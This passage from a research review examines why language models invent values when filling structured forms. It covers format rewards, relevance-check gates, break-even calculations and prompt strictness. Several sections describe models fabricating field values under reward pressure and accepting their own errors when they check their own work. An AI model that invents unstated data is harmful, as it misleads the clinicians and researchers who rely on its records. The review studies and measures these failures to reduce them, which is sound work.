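The rules in *GRACE* show how a format reward could encourage invention. A well-formed response that wrongly relies on the evidence still earns the format reward, while an honest refusal in ordinary prose earns nothing. If the format had no place for abstention, the model would earn more by inventing an answer. But all four designs include a valid way to abstain, much as a schema can include an escape value, so the model can abstain honestly without losing the format reward.

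*Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) comes closest to observing the effect of a format reward. A model wrote checklist records for chest X-rays, and the reward counted any record that broke the schema as wrong. In this type of training, the model learns from differences in score among several records for the same image. In 17% of cases, the scores differed only because some records were invalid, so the model could learn only the format from them.

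Over 70 training steps, invalid records fell from 8.4% to 0.4%. The model also began to list all 12 findings on the checklist, up from an average of 10.4, while the number it marked as present stayed between 4.6 and 4.9. It learned to complete the form without claiming more abnormalities, which is weak evidence against the idea that a format reward causes invention. But an entry other than "present" can also be an invention if it rules out a finding without evidence. The reward also depended on correct content, so the run did not isolate the effect of the format rule.

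Preference training could also favour completed forms through the reward model it often uses, which learns from human ratings to predict which of two answers people would prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and reward models inherit this bias. The paper is a review, and here it summarises earlier work on ordinary answers rather than records. Nobody appears to have tested whether reward models score a record with an invented value above the same record with the field left null, although the test would need few resources.

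### Is invention built into the model?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation altogether. They argue that a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, learns which words go together but has no access to the world those words describe. It must always produce a next token, and its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, so it has no internal basis for deciding when to abstain. In their view, better rewards might change the style of its answers, but it would still fill gaps with plausible fiction.

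As evidence, they cite their earlier work on a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks a model's claims against a structured database of facts and forces the model to abstain if a claim fails. They report that the oracle prevented all false answers. This shows that a filter with access to the facts can block false claims, but it does not show how far training could have reduced them.

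A model can decline to answer by generating "null" or "I don't know", since these are sequences of tokens like any other. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept this, but argue that such an abstention is just another learned pattern and that the model cannot tell when it is appropriate.

The training results contradict the claim that models have no basis for deciding when to abstain. If that were true, training them to abstain more often would also make them reject more answerable questions. In *EviBench*, supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-Omni's correct abstentions from 23% to 83% and lowered its needless abstentions from 27% to 13%. The probing studies in the previous section also found a signal of answerability inside several models. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same for reasoning models, whose internal states reflected whether a problem was solvable even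 though their answers often did not.

A weaker version of the rebuttal still holds, because training has not eliminated invention in any of these studies and an external check may catch some of what remains. Even after the paired method, Qwen3-Omni failed to abstain on 11% of the questions that required it. The two sides also disagree less than the rebuttal implies. Kalai and colleagues argue that learning to predict text produces some false statements even from error-free data, and they use incentives to explain why later training does not remove those statements.

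The claim that models lack access to the world is also less relevant to extraction than to general knowledge, because a model can decide whether a clinic note states a smoking status from the note alone.

### The experiment that would isolate format

To test Usman's hypothesis, researchers would have to vary the format reward and hold everything else constant. They could start with one model that abstains in prose and train four copies of it on the same documents, some of which have blank fields. Two copies would earn points only for correct content, which a tolerant grader would recognise even in a malformed record. The other two would also earn points for a valid record. Within each pair, one copy would get credit for correct nulls and the other would not.

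The researchers would then test all four copies on matched documents with and without the requested value. Each copy would answer in prose, in a schema that has escape values, and in one that doesn't. If the hypothesis is right, the copies rewarded for format should invent more values than the others when the schema has no escape values, but not in prose. If all the copies without credit for nulls invent values equally often, the cause is the reward for answering. Results on the documents that contain the value would show whether any copy had learned to leave everything blank.

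Choosing a starting model is difficult because all nine open models in PhantomFill invented a reaction in at least 65% of their prose answers, which leaves little abstention for a format reward to remove. Researchers could first train one of these models to abstain, using a mixture like that of Shi and colleagues, or start with a more capable open model.

No published study appears to have run this experiment. Researchers could run a partial version with Tülu 3, whose intermediate models and training data are public. They would repeat its reinforcement learning stage with the maths rewards but without the rewards for following instructions. This would show whether the instruction rewards contributed to the loss of abstention.

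## Does checking relevance before extraction reduce invented values?

A relevance check reduces invented values, but how much depends heavily on how the system behaves without it. In the most direct test, on a form for emergency patients, the check removed roughly five in six false values from a system that had no worked examples, but only one in five from a system that had them. In an older experiment with GPT-4, a relevance check let through more false values than true ones.

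### How the gate works

A gate runs the same short procedure for every combination of passage and field:

1. Ask whether the passage contains the field's value, and accept only "yes" or "no".
2. If the answer is "no", record "unknown" and move on to the next field.
3. If the answer is "yes", ask for the value and record it.

For the clinic note, the model should answer "yes" for age and blood pressure and "no" for smoking status, so it doesn't have to choose between "never", "former" and "current".

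A relevance check should help for two reasons. First, a model can always answer a yes-or-no question truthfully, even when the schema gives it no way to report that a value is missing. GPT-5.5, which invented a reaction only when the schema required one, would presumably have answered "no" to a relevance check, though Usman did not test this. Second, the question specifies what to look for, which helped the judges in Fox and colleagues' study find missing facts.

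A relevance check needs to test whether the passage states the value, because a passage can be on topic without stating it. For example, "Discussed the risks of smoking" concerns smoking but does not give the patient's smoking status. A check that only tests whether the note is relevant to smoking should accept it, and the model must then invent a status.

A gate's effect also depends on whether it covers a whole passage or a single field. A gate per passage checks once whether the passage contains anything worth extracting. It would accept the clinic note because of the age and blood pressure, so it would not prevent an invented smoking status. A gate per field checks each field separately, which protects the smoking field but takes 134 questions for a form with 134 items. The two designs are the same when a system extracts only one kind of value.

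A relevance check prevents fewer invented values when it makes mistakes on the same passages as the extraction step. In the hypothetical test of 100 clinic notes, the model invented a smoking status for 12 of the 40 notes that had none. Suppose the check wrongly accepts four of those 40. If the four are a random selection, the model will invent a status for about 30% of them, so about one invented value remains. If all four are among the 12 notes for which the model invented a status, four remain. When one model does both the check and the extraction, the result will probably be closer to four, because the same misleading phrase can cause both errors.

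### What gets past a gate

Polak and Morgan (2023) describe and test ChatExtract, an early system that checks relevance before extracting materials data from research papers, in *Extracting Accurate Materials Data from Research Papers with Conversational Language Models*. They needed the check because, even in papers selected by keyword, only about one sentence in 100 contained the property they wanted.

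The main test used bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression. Bulk modulus is hard to extract because papers often report it alongside other elastic properties with similar names, similar values and the same units. Many irrelevant sentences are therefore about closely related properties.

Polak and Morgan went through sentences by hand until they had 100 that stated a bulk modulus. These contained 179 data points, each consisting of a material, a value and a unit. They also labelled 9,164 sentences that did not state one. A simple program then removed the irrelevant sentences that contained no numbers, which left 1,912. This crude relevance check discarded 79% of the irrelevant sentences without using a language model, and it is unlikely to lose real values because a bulk modulus is a number.

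ChatExtract asks the model whether a sentence contains a value and unit for the property, and drops the sentence if the answer is "no". If the answer is "yes", it adds the paper's title and the preceding sentence, which usually name the material, and asks whether there is one value or several. For a single value, it asks separately for the number, the unit and the material, and allows "None" each time. For several values, it asks for a table and then asks follow-up questions about every entry. These questions are worded to suggest that the entry may be wrong, and they require a yes or no answer. ChatExtract discards the whole sentence after one negative answer.

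Polak and Morgan also ran the system without the follow-up questions. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, had a recall of 98.9% but a precision of only 42.7% without them. With them, its recall was 87.7% and its precision 90.8%. The table converts these percentages, and those for the older GPT-3.5, into approximate counts.

| Model and checks | True entries (of 179) | False entries |
|---|---|---|
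| GPT-4, gate only | 177 | 238 |
| GPT-4, gate and follow-up questions | 157 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5, gate only | 140 | 388 |
| GPT-3.5, gate and follow-up questions | 117 | 50 |

If 177 true entries (98.9% of 179) make up 42.7% of everything returned, the system returned 415 entries, of which 238 were false.

Nearly all of the 238 values were invented. In passages that contained a bulk modulus, GPT-4's precision without follow-up questions was at least 99%, which allows for only about one false entry. The other 237 came from passages that contained none but that the gate had accepted. A passage can yield several entries, so at most 237 of the 1,912 irrelevant passages produced any, which means the gate and the extraction prompts together stopped at least 88%. But there were 19 irrelevant passages for each relevant one, so the few that got through still produced more entries than all the relevant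 passages together.

Both versions of the system had the gate, so the experiment could not measure how many invented values the gate prevented, only how many remained. The follow-up questions then removed 93% of the false entries and 11% of the true ones. These questions are a form of evidence check, since they test a value after extraction. GPT-4 still found 177 of the 179 data points, so the gate discarded very few of them.

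The same paper reports a more encouraging result for tables. Polak and Morgan had GPT-4 judge whether each of 163 tables contained bulk modulus data, and 58 did. Its precision was 95% and its recall 98%, so it wrongly accepted about three of the 105 irrelevant tables. It then extracted values with 91% precision without any follow-up questions, and badly converted files caused most of the remaining errors. Tables are easier to read than sentences. The data was also present in 36% of the tables, compared with 5% of the sentences in the test, so GPT-4 had fewer opportunities to invent values.

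A relevance check that judges by topic can accept sources that lack the value to be extracted. When GPT-4 judged from captions alone whether figures contained a bulk modulus, its precision was 80%. Most of the figures it wrongly accepted had captions that mentioned a fitted equation of state, a curve that relates a material's pressure to its volume. Bulk modulus is a key quantity in such a fit, so the guess was reasonable, but the figures did not give its value.

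These models are more than three years old, and a current one would probably confuse bulk modulus with related properties less often. Any remaining errors would still make up a larger share of the extracted values when few passages contain the value.

### A test with and without the gate

A 2026 competition on medical forms, organised by the CL4Health workshop, produced the comparison that ChatExtract lacks. Participants filled in a 134-item research form for emergency patients with shortness of breath, using notes from the same Turin hospital that supplied Kaczmarek and colleagues. According to the *task definition*, the right answer is "unknown" 95% of the time. The organisers released ten completed forms for training and 80 for development, and tested the systems on another 200. Professional translators had put the notes into English for teams that did not want to work in Italian.

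In *sebis at CRF Filling 2026*, Sommer, Till and Matthes (2026) of the Technical University of Munich checked whether each field was covered in the note before extracting its value. They used MedGemma 27B, running on their own computers. For each field, the first prompt asks whether the note contains information about it, and the model must answer only "y" or "n". The prompt also tells the model not to make assumptions and to pay attention to negations. If the answer is "n", the system records "unknown". If it is "y", a second prompt asks for the value but still accepts "unknown", so the model can decline at this step too.

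Both prompts include ten worked examples for the item, one from each training note. To find out how much the gate and the examples each contribute, Sommer and colleagues ran the system with neither, one or both. Macro-F1, the competition's measure, averages the F1 scores of the possible answers, so a rare answer counts as much as "unknown".

| System | Macro-F1 | True positives | False positives | False negatives |
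|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.330 | 7.35% | 92.35% | 0.30% |
| Gate only | 0.423 | 26.15% | 66.00% | 7.85% |
| Examples only | 0.572 | 40.00% | 50.46% | 9.54% |
| Gate and examples | 0.604 | 40.56% | 44.66% | 14.79% |

The last three columns, which Sommer and colleagues label as rates, appear to be shares of a single total made up of true positives, false positives and false negatives, leaving out correct "unknown" answers. The three columns add up to 100% in every row, apart from rounding. If they were rates in the usual sense, the true-positive and false-negative rates alone would add up to 100%, because both are shares of the stated values, but in the first row they add up to 7.65%.

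These shares understate the gate's effect because the total shrinks along with the false positives. Comparing the false positives with the number of stated values is more informative, because that number is the same in every run. If each stated value counts as either a true positive or a false negative, the baseline produced 92.35 false positives for every 7.65 stated values, or 1,207 per 100. The next table gives this ratio for all four systems. Its last column estimates the fabrication rate by assuming that 95% of the fields were blank and that all the false positives were in blank fields.

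| System | False values per 100 stated values | Stated values found | Precision | Fabrication rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,207 | 96% | 7% | 64% |
| Gate only | 194 | 77% | 28% | 10% |
| Examples only | 102 | 81% | 44% | 5% |
| Gate and examples | 81 | 73% | 48% | 4% |

Without examples, the gate removed 84% of the false values, compared with 21% with examples. But it also raised the share of stated values that the system failed to return correctly, from 4% to 23% without examples and from 19% to 27% with them. Whether the gate is worth using depends on the presence rate and on how harmful each kind of error is.

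Using the examples alone left about half as many false values as using the relevance check alone, and the system also found slightly more of the values stated in the source text. For anyone who has ten completed forms, adding them to the prompt is therefore a better first step than building a relevance check.

The examples may have worked partly by teaching the model how rarely the notes give a value for an item. *LLM StructCore* (Zabolotnii, 2026), which describes a rival system, reports counts for the same ten training notes. These counts imply that the notes together contain at most 79 stated values. The form has 134 items, so at least 55 had no positive example. For those items, all ten notes had the answer "unknown" (or "n" at the gate). This would discourage the model from inventing values, but also encourage it to reject real ones.

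### How far the Munich result can be trusted

In Sommer and colleagues' table, the system with neither gate nor examples missed very few stated values but invented many. Their text calls this system "overly conservative" and says that it missed most positive cases, probably because they read the table's 7.35% as a true-positive rate, which would mean that the system had found only 7% of the stated values. Their claim that the gate improved recall is wrong for the same reason. On the derived figures, the gate lowered recall from 96% to 77% without examples and from 81% to 73% with them.

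They don't make clear which notes they used for the comparison. They describe the test set as part of the official training data, but that has only ten notes, all of which served as examples. If the test notes were among them, the prompts contained the answers. This seems unlikely, since a model that could see the answers would probably have scored well above 0.604. They may have used the 80 development notes instead. The complete system scored 0.55 on the 200 hidden notes, not far below its score in the comparison.

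The estimated fabrication rates depend on the presence rate, which is the share of fields with a stated value. Zabolotnii's counts for the 80 development notes imply 364 stated values among 10,720 fields, or 3.4%, compared with 5% in the task definition. At 3.4%, all four estimates would be about a third lower, and the baseline estimate would be 42%.

Even 42% is suspiciously high for this model. In *eCREAM-MedCorpus*, Labruna, Bertolini and colleagues (2026) tested MedGemma 27B on 857 notes from the same hospital, using an almost identical form with 132 items. They put each item in a separate prompt, without a gate or examples. The model answered 93.7% of the items correctly, so it cannot have invented values for more than about 6% of the blank fields.

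The notes were in Italian rather than English, and the prompts and the mix of patients differed, but none of this obviously explains a sevenfold difference. The cause may be the wording of the baseline prompt. Many items are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has a foreign body in the airways, and a model that answers "no" whenever the note doesn't mention the item will invent hundreds of values. Whatever the cause, the gate's most impressive result comes from a baseline with an unusual number of errors to remove. The 21% reduction in the system with examples better indicates how much a gate improves a reasonable prompt. However, this is only one comparison with one model, without any measure of how much the result would vary with other notes.

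### One question at a time or the whole form at once

The systems in the Munich comparison all prompted for one item at a time, and the results of Labruna and colleagues suggest that this can cause invented values. They tested MedGemma and its general-purpose base model, Gemma 3 27B, with one item per prompt, one group of related items per prompt, and the whole form in a single prompt. None of these setups included a gate.

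The reported figures are accuracies rather than fabrication rates, but they set limits on the fabrication rate. A program that always answered "unknown" would have been right 97.8% of the time, so the notes stated only 2.2% of the values. With one item per prompt, MedGemma was wrong 6.3% of the time. Inventions make up at least 4.1 percentage points of that error, if it got every stated value wrong, and at most all 6.3, if it got every stated value right. The table gives both limits as a share of the blank fields.

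| Model | One item per prompt | One group per prompt | Whole form in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 12–14% | 3–5% | 1–3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 4–6% | 1–3% | 0–3% |

Without a relevance check, asking for the whole form at once cut Gemma's invented values by at least three-quarters and MedGemma's by at least a third. It didn't seem to make the models much worse at finding stated values. Gemma's macro-F1 rose from 0.602 in the first column to 0.675 in the last, while MedGemma's hardly changed, from 0.670 to 0.669. MedGemma scored highest, at 0.702, when asked for groups of related items.

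Labruna and colleagues suggest that related items give the model useful context. Another possible reason is that a question about a single item implies that the note contains information about it, whereas a list of 132 items makes it obvious that most do not apply to a short note. Neither explanation has direct support, because the experiment changed only the grouping.

A gate for each field also has to ask about one item at a time, so some of its benefit in the Munich comparison may come from undoing the harm of asking for values that way. A fairer comparison would be with a single prompt for the whole form, but nobody appears to have made it. The single prompt is also much faster. MedGemma took 31 hours to process the 857 notes with one item per prompt, and an hour and a half with the whole form in one prompt. A gate for each field needs as many prompts as the slower method, plus another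 for every "yes", although its one-letter answers are quick to generate.

A relevance check could instead cover all the fields at once. In response to one prompt, the model would list the fields that the note states, and in response to a second, it would extract only those. None of these studies tested this version.

### A rival system that summarises first

Zabolotnii's system for the same competition has a step that works somewhat like a relevance check. A large language model first summarises the note under nine headings, such as vital signs and medications, and is told to include only facts stated in the note. A conventional program then fills in the 134 items from the summary and marks any it cannot find or infer there as "unknown". The summary filters the note without the model having to answer a separate question for each item.

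With Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model, the system got 236 values right in the 80 English development notes, with 170 false positives and 128 false negatives. It returned fewer false positives than the complete Munich system (47 per 100 stated values, compared with 81), but it also found fewer of the stated values (65%, compared with 73%). On the hidden test notes it scored 0.63, above Sommer and colleagues' 0.55 but below the winning entry's 0.68.

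This is weak evidence that summarising works better than a gate. Zabolotnii's model was 25 times larger, and the program also runs an evidence check that discards some unsupported values after extraction. Zabolotnii did not test the system without the summary, but did note that a small model often failed to produce a valid record when it had to fill in all 134 items directly.

False negatives, or facts missing from the summary, make up 128 of the 298 errors (43%), not the more than 85% that the article states. False positives were the larger problem, despite an instruction not to infer or guess and a program to remove unsupported values.

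### A separately trained gate

The relevance check can also use a different model from the one that extracts the values. Trivedi, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) used this design in *A Hybrid Supervised-LLM Pipeline for Actionable Suggestion Mining in Unstructured Customer Reviews* to find suggestions such as "add more vegetarian options" in reviews of restaurants and ice-cream shops. Only 14% to 18% of the reviews in their test sets contain a suggestion.

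The relevance check uses RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, trained on 1,110 labelled reviews. The training put extra weight on recall, because rejected reviews never reach the rest of the system. Gemma 3 27B then extracts suggestions from the accepted reviews.

As a relevance check, RoBERTa had a precision of 90% and a recall of 92%, while Gemma, prompted to do the same job, had 72% and 68%. Given the share of reviews that contained a suggestion, this means RoBERTa wrongly accepted about 2% of the irrelevant reviews and Gemma about 5%. RoBERTa, the smaller model, was also much faster, since Gemma took three to six seconds for a typical review. However, RoBERTa needs labelled training data, which could mean labelling hundreds of examples for each item on a 134-item form.

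Trivedi and colleagues also compared the complete system, including the gate, with Gemma alone on 150 reviews. They used automatic scores that measure how close the output is in meaning to a human annotator's answer. The complete system scored 0.92 on BERTScore and 0.89 on BLEURT, while Gemma alone scored 0.87 and 0.84. The researchers did not count invented suggestions, and the number can't be inferred from these scores, because either an invented suggestion or a clumsy paraphrase might lower them.

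The gate may not have caused the improvement. If it were the only difference between the two systems, both would produce the same text for any review the gate accepted. But the system with the gate scored 0.32 on exact agreement with the annotator's wording, while Gemma alone scored 0.56. Trivedi and colleagues explain that the complete system rewrites suggestions in a standard form. Gemma alone apparently did this less, which suggests that the instructions also differed.

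The gate's results in other industries are more useful because they show what happens when the presence rate changes. Precision fell sharply in four industries that were not in the training data. Trivedi and colleagues attribute the drop to specialised vocabulary, such as "escrow", and to the way people in each industry phrase requests. But suggestions were also much rarer in these reviews, which alone lowers precision. The last column of the table gives the estimated share of irrelevant reviews that the gate accepted.

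| Industry | Reviews with a suggestion | Precision | Irrelevant reviews accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants and ice cream | 16% | 90% | 2% |
| Real estate | 10% | 84% | 2% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 69% | 2% |
| Finance | 3% | 58% | 2% |
| Automotive | 6% | 55% | 5% |

In three of the four new industries, the gate rejected irrelevant reviews about as well as it had with restaurants. Vocabulary seems to have made a real difference only in the automotive reviews. The estimates are rough because each new industry had only 9 to 31 reviews with a suggestion, and the published recall figures do not correspond to whole numbers of reviews. Still, they suggest that a trained gate can transfer to new material better than its precision implies.

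Even a perfect relevance check cannot stop a model from inventing details when it processes a relevant passage. In one example from Trivedi and colleagues, a customer asks for more outdoor seating because "it gets crowded". The system rewrites this as a request for more seating "to handle evening crowds". The excerpt does not mention evenings, so unless the rest of the review does, the model added that detail. Trivedi and colleagues list the example as a success and say that the rewrite preserves the meaning and improves the context.

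## How many real values does the relevance check discard?

In one published system, a relevance check discarded at most about 1% of the real values, while in another test two models rejected around 40% of the relevant documents. How much such losses matter depends mainly on how often the passages contain the value. If one passage in a hundred contains it, even an inaccurate check prevents far more inventions than it causes omissions, but if half of them do, a check with fairly low error rates can discard more real values than it prevents false ones.

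### The break-even condition

Six quantities decide whether a gate is worth using:

- *p*, the presence rate;
- *f*, the fabrication rate without a gate, as a share of the cases where the value is absent;
- *a*, the share of absent cases that the gate wrongly lets through;
- *g*, the fabrication rate among the absent cases it lets through;
- *m*, the gate miss rate, or the share of stated values whose passage the gate rejects;
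- *r*, the extractor's recall.

The value is absent in a share 1 − p of all cases. Without a gate, the extractor invents a value in f of these. With one, it sees only a of them and invents a value in g of those, so the fabrication rate falls from f to a × g. The value is present in the remaining share p. The gate rejects m of these, and the extractor would have got r of the rejected ones right. The gate therefore pays when

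(harm of a fabrication) × (1 − p) × (f − a × g) > (harm of an omission) × p × m × r.

The table shows this calculation for 10,000 cases. The gate's error rates (a = 0.10, g = 0.20 and m = 0.05) are illustrative in every row. The extractor's figures are also illustrative in the first two rows, while those in the last two are approximate figures from the emergency notes in Turin and the South African maternity forms.

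| Case | p | f | r | Fabrications avoided | Real values lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value rarely present | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 297 | 5 |
| Value present half the time | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 150 | 238 |
| Emergency notes, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.43 | 405 | 8 |
| Maternity forms, GPT-5.4 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 200 | 190 |

In the first row, the gate prevents 9,900 × 0.03 = 297 fabrications and loses 100 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75 real values. In the second row, the same gate does more harm than good unless a fabrication is at least 1.6 times as bad as an omission. If the two errors are equally bad, the gate's harm equals its benefit at a presence rate of 39%. If a clinic considers a fabrication five times as bad as an omission, that rate rises to 76%.

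A quick calculation can rule out a gate before anyone builds it, because no gate can prevent more inventions than the extractor makes. In the second row, the extractor invents 250 values. If discarding a stated value is as bad as inventing one, even a gate that stopped all 250 inventions would have to discard fewer than 5.3% of the stated values to be worthwhile.

The condition assumes that the gate and the extractor fail on different passages. If both would fail on the same badly written sentence, the gate loses nothing by rejecting it. The condition also ignores the values that the extractor would have misread, some of which the gate blocks. An extractor recall of 0.95 is optimistic too. In one setting of *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a recall of 86.9%. With a weaker extractor, the gate loses fewer correct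 values, because the extractor would have found fewer of them.

### Why the gate lets through the worst cases

In the example, the extractor invents a value in 20% of the absent cases that pass the gate (g = 0.20), compared with 5% of all absent cases (f = 0.05). The rate is likely to be higher among cases that pass because the same misleading phrase can cause errors in both the gate and the extractor.

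The share of inventions that the gate prevents depends as much on the size of this gap as on the share of absent cases the gate rejects. With f = 0.05 and a = 0.10, the gate prevents 90% of the inventions if g equals f, and 60% if g is 0.20. It prevents none if g is 0.50, because then every invention comes from a passage the gate accepted. A developer therefore can't tell what share of inventions a gate prevents just from knowing that it rejects 90% of irrelevant passages.

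The overlap is probably largest when one model does both jobs. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models answer questions about medical images and then judge wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had written it itself. A model that accepts half of the other models' errors would then accept 70% to 90% of its own.

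The relevance check runs before there is an answer to judge, so another of their results is more applicable. When the models retried questions they had got wrong, without seeing their first answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. A fresh prompt evidently does not produce an independent judgement. However, these were small models reading images, and the overlap may be smaller for text.

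*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) shows mathematically that repeating the check with the same model helps less than it seems to. Each error has its own probability of passing the check, so the errors that pass once tend to be the ones most likely to pass again. Suppose half of the answers are right and a check accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. After five checks, 99.8% of the accepted answers would be right if the checks were independent, but 95.3% if the correlation between them were 0.3.

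If the checker never catches some kinds of error, repeating the check will not remove them. Han recommends using a different family of model or a different source of evidence instead of more checks of the same kind. This is sensible, although Han tested the theory only on simulated data.

### Losses over a whole record

A miss rate of 5% per field can leave a large share of records incomplete. If a source states k values and the check misses each one independently with probability m, the chance that it keeps all of them is (1 − m)^k. With m = 0.05, this is 74% for six values and 36% for twenty. A heart-disease risk calculation that needs six values would therefore be impossible for about a quarter of the patients whose notes state all six.

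Inventions accumulate in the same way. A typical note in the emergency-form competition contained values for about five of the 134 items. At the illustrative rates, the extractor would invent more than six values per note without a gate and between two and three with one. The gate would reject at least one real value in 23% of notes, which seems an acceptable trade-off. On a form with 20 stated fields and 20 blank ones, the gate would reduce inventions from 1 per record to 0.4 but lose nearly one real value per record. In practice, the rejected real values probably cluster in badly written notes, so fewer records would lose values but those records would lose more.

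Splitting a long document into passages also changes the error rates. If a relevance check runs separately on 20 passages and wrongly accepts 10% of those without the value, it will accept at least one passage in 88% of the documents that lack the value, provided its errors are independent. Splitting gives a real value more chances to get through only if the value appears in several passages.

### How well models judge whether a value is present

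*Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) introduced NoMIRACL, an early large test of this skill. It has questions in 18 languages, each with up to ten Wikipedia passages that native speakers had judged for relevance. The model had to reply either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know", which is what a gate does. The "hallucination rate", which corresponds to a, is the share of unanswerable questions for which the model replied "yes". The "error rate", which corresponds to m, is the share of answerable questions for which it replied "I don't know".

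Three later studies also allow both rates to be compared:

- Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as an automatic rater. It judged whether a text contained enough information for a definite answer, in 115 difficult cases that people had labelled.
- Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open models to answer a question from the supplied passages or reply "unanswerable". The models did this in a single step, without a separate gate.
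- Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, asked three models whether whole Wikipedia articles were relevant to a search query.

| Study and model | Absent or irrelevant cases accepted (a) | Present or relevant cases rejected (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 6% |
| Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4 (English only) | 42% | 5% |
| Thakur and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 40% | 26% |
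| Thakur and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 27% | 45% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3 32B | 49% | 12% |
| Chen and colleagues, Phi-4 | 40% | 18% |
| Saha and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 10% |
| Saha and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini | 22% | 39% |
| Saha and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 43% |

The figures from Saha and colleagues are for the 2009 half of their collection and for the irrelevant articles that search engines had ranked highest. GPT-4.1-mini wrongly accepted only 12% of the irrelevant articles ranked lower.

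Only Gemini comes close to the illustrative gate on both counts. Its precision and recall are both 93.5%, which implies that it rejected 4 of 62 sufficient texts and accepted 4 of 53 insufficient ones. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 3% to 15%. Without the single worked example in its prompt, Gemini rejected 8 sufficient texts and accepted 7 insufficient ones. The gates in the previous section fall within the same broad range. ChatExtract's lost at most two of 179 data points, while the Munich system's lost between a tenth and a fifth of the stated values the system would otherwise have found.

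A miss rate of 39% is too high for most extraction systems. In the worked example with a presence rate of 50%, the relevance check would discard about 1,850 real values to prevent at most 250 invented ones. Even at a presence rate of 1%, it would discard 37 of the 95 real values the extractor would have found, though it could prevent up to 495 invented ones.

Saha and colleagues conclude that more capable models judge relevance more strictly, but their results support this only weakly. They treat GPT-4o-mini, the strictest of the three, as the most advanced, but OpenAI released it before GPT-4.1-mini, which is generally the stronger model. The remaining evidence is that one small open model, Llama, accepted far more articles than the two commercial models. Saha and colleagues also used different decision rules, accepting an article if Llama gave relevance a probability of at least 0.5 but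 taking a plain yes or no from the other two. The commercial models did, however, separate relevant from irrelevant articles better, accepting relevant ones at a rate nearly 40 percentage points higher, compared with 20 for Llama.

In the same study, the yes-or-no question itself may have caused some of the misses. GPT-4.1-mini rejected 39% of the relevant articles when asked whether they were relevant. When the researchers instead asked it to copy out the relevant parts of the same articles, it replied that there were none in only 0.4% to 7% of cases, depending on the worked examples in the prompt. The second prompt implied that something was relevant, so it would probably also lead the model to copy passages from irrelevant articles, but the researchers did not test this. Still, a model that answers "no" to the relevance question may have been able to find the value.

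### Correct answers from insufficient text

Joren and colleagues found that leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions for which the supplied text was insufficient. Abstaining whenever the rater finds the text insufficient would have blocked all of these correct answers, so they call that approach "heavy-handed".

This objection is much weaker in extraction. Joren and colleagues attribute most of the correct answers to facts the models already knew from training. Others came from lucky guesses on questions with few possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions. A lucky guess about an unstated value is still a fabrication, so blocking it removes no real value from the record.

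Some of the blocked answers would be real losses, because the rater sometimes made mistakes and some answers required the model to combine facts across a long text. But a test that scores only whether the final answer is true will count every blocked true answer as a loss, and so overstate how many real values a relevance check discards.

### Stricter and more lenient gates

Small changes to a prompt can reduce one error while increasing the other. Thakur and colleagues tried three variations of their prompt on Mistral 7B and got these averages across the 18 languages.

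| Prompt | Unanswerable questions accepted | Answerable questions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0% | 25.5% |
| Tells the model that it is an evaluator | 48.7% | 19.2% |
| Repeats the instructions at the end | 55.9% | 10.3% |
| Asks for a step-by-step explanation first | 30.3% | 33.8% |

No variation improved both rates. Repeating the instructions saved about 15 of every 100 answerable questions but let through about 16 more of every 100 unanswerable ones. If half the passages contain the value, those gains and losses are about equal in number. If only 1% do, repeating the instructions would save about 15 real values in 10,000 passages and send nearly 1,600 more irrelevant passages to the extractor.

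Wording that encourages doubt can also make models reject sound input. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) prompted models to check whether a question rested on a false premise. The models challenged sound premises as well as false ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Using a probe of the model's internal state to decide when to apply the prompt tripled the precision of the challenges.

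The effect of strictness is clearer in a simulation with chest X-rays. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) studied a system that drafts a report on an X-ray after reading the reports of the three most similar earlier X-rays. The system often copied other patients' findings into its drafts. The simulated gates kept or discarded each of the three earlier reports.

For each of 100 X-rays, the researchers counted the findings in the kept reports that the new patient did not have. They also measured coverage, the share of the patient's real findings that the kept reports mentioned. Most of the gates used an overlap score, the number of findings two reports share divided by the number that appear in either.

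| Gate | Reports kept (of 3) | Unsupported findings | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.18 | 0.60 |
| Lenient (overlap of at least 0.2) | 1.42 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Middle (overlap of at least 0.4) | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Strict (no finding that the patient lacks) | 1.28 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

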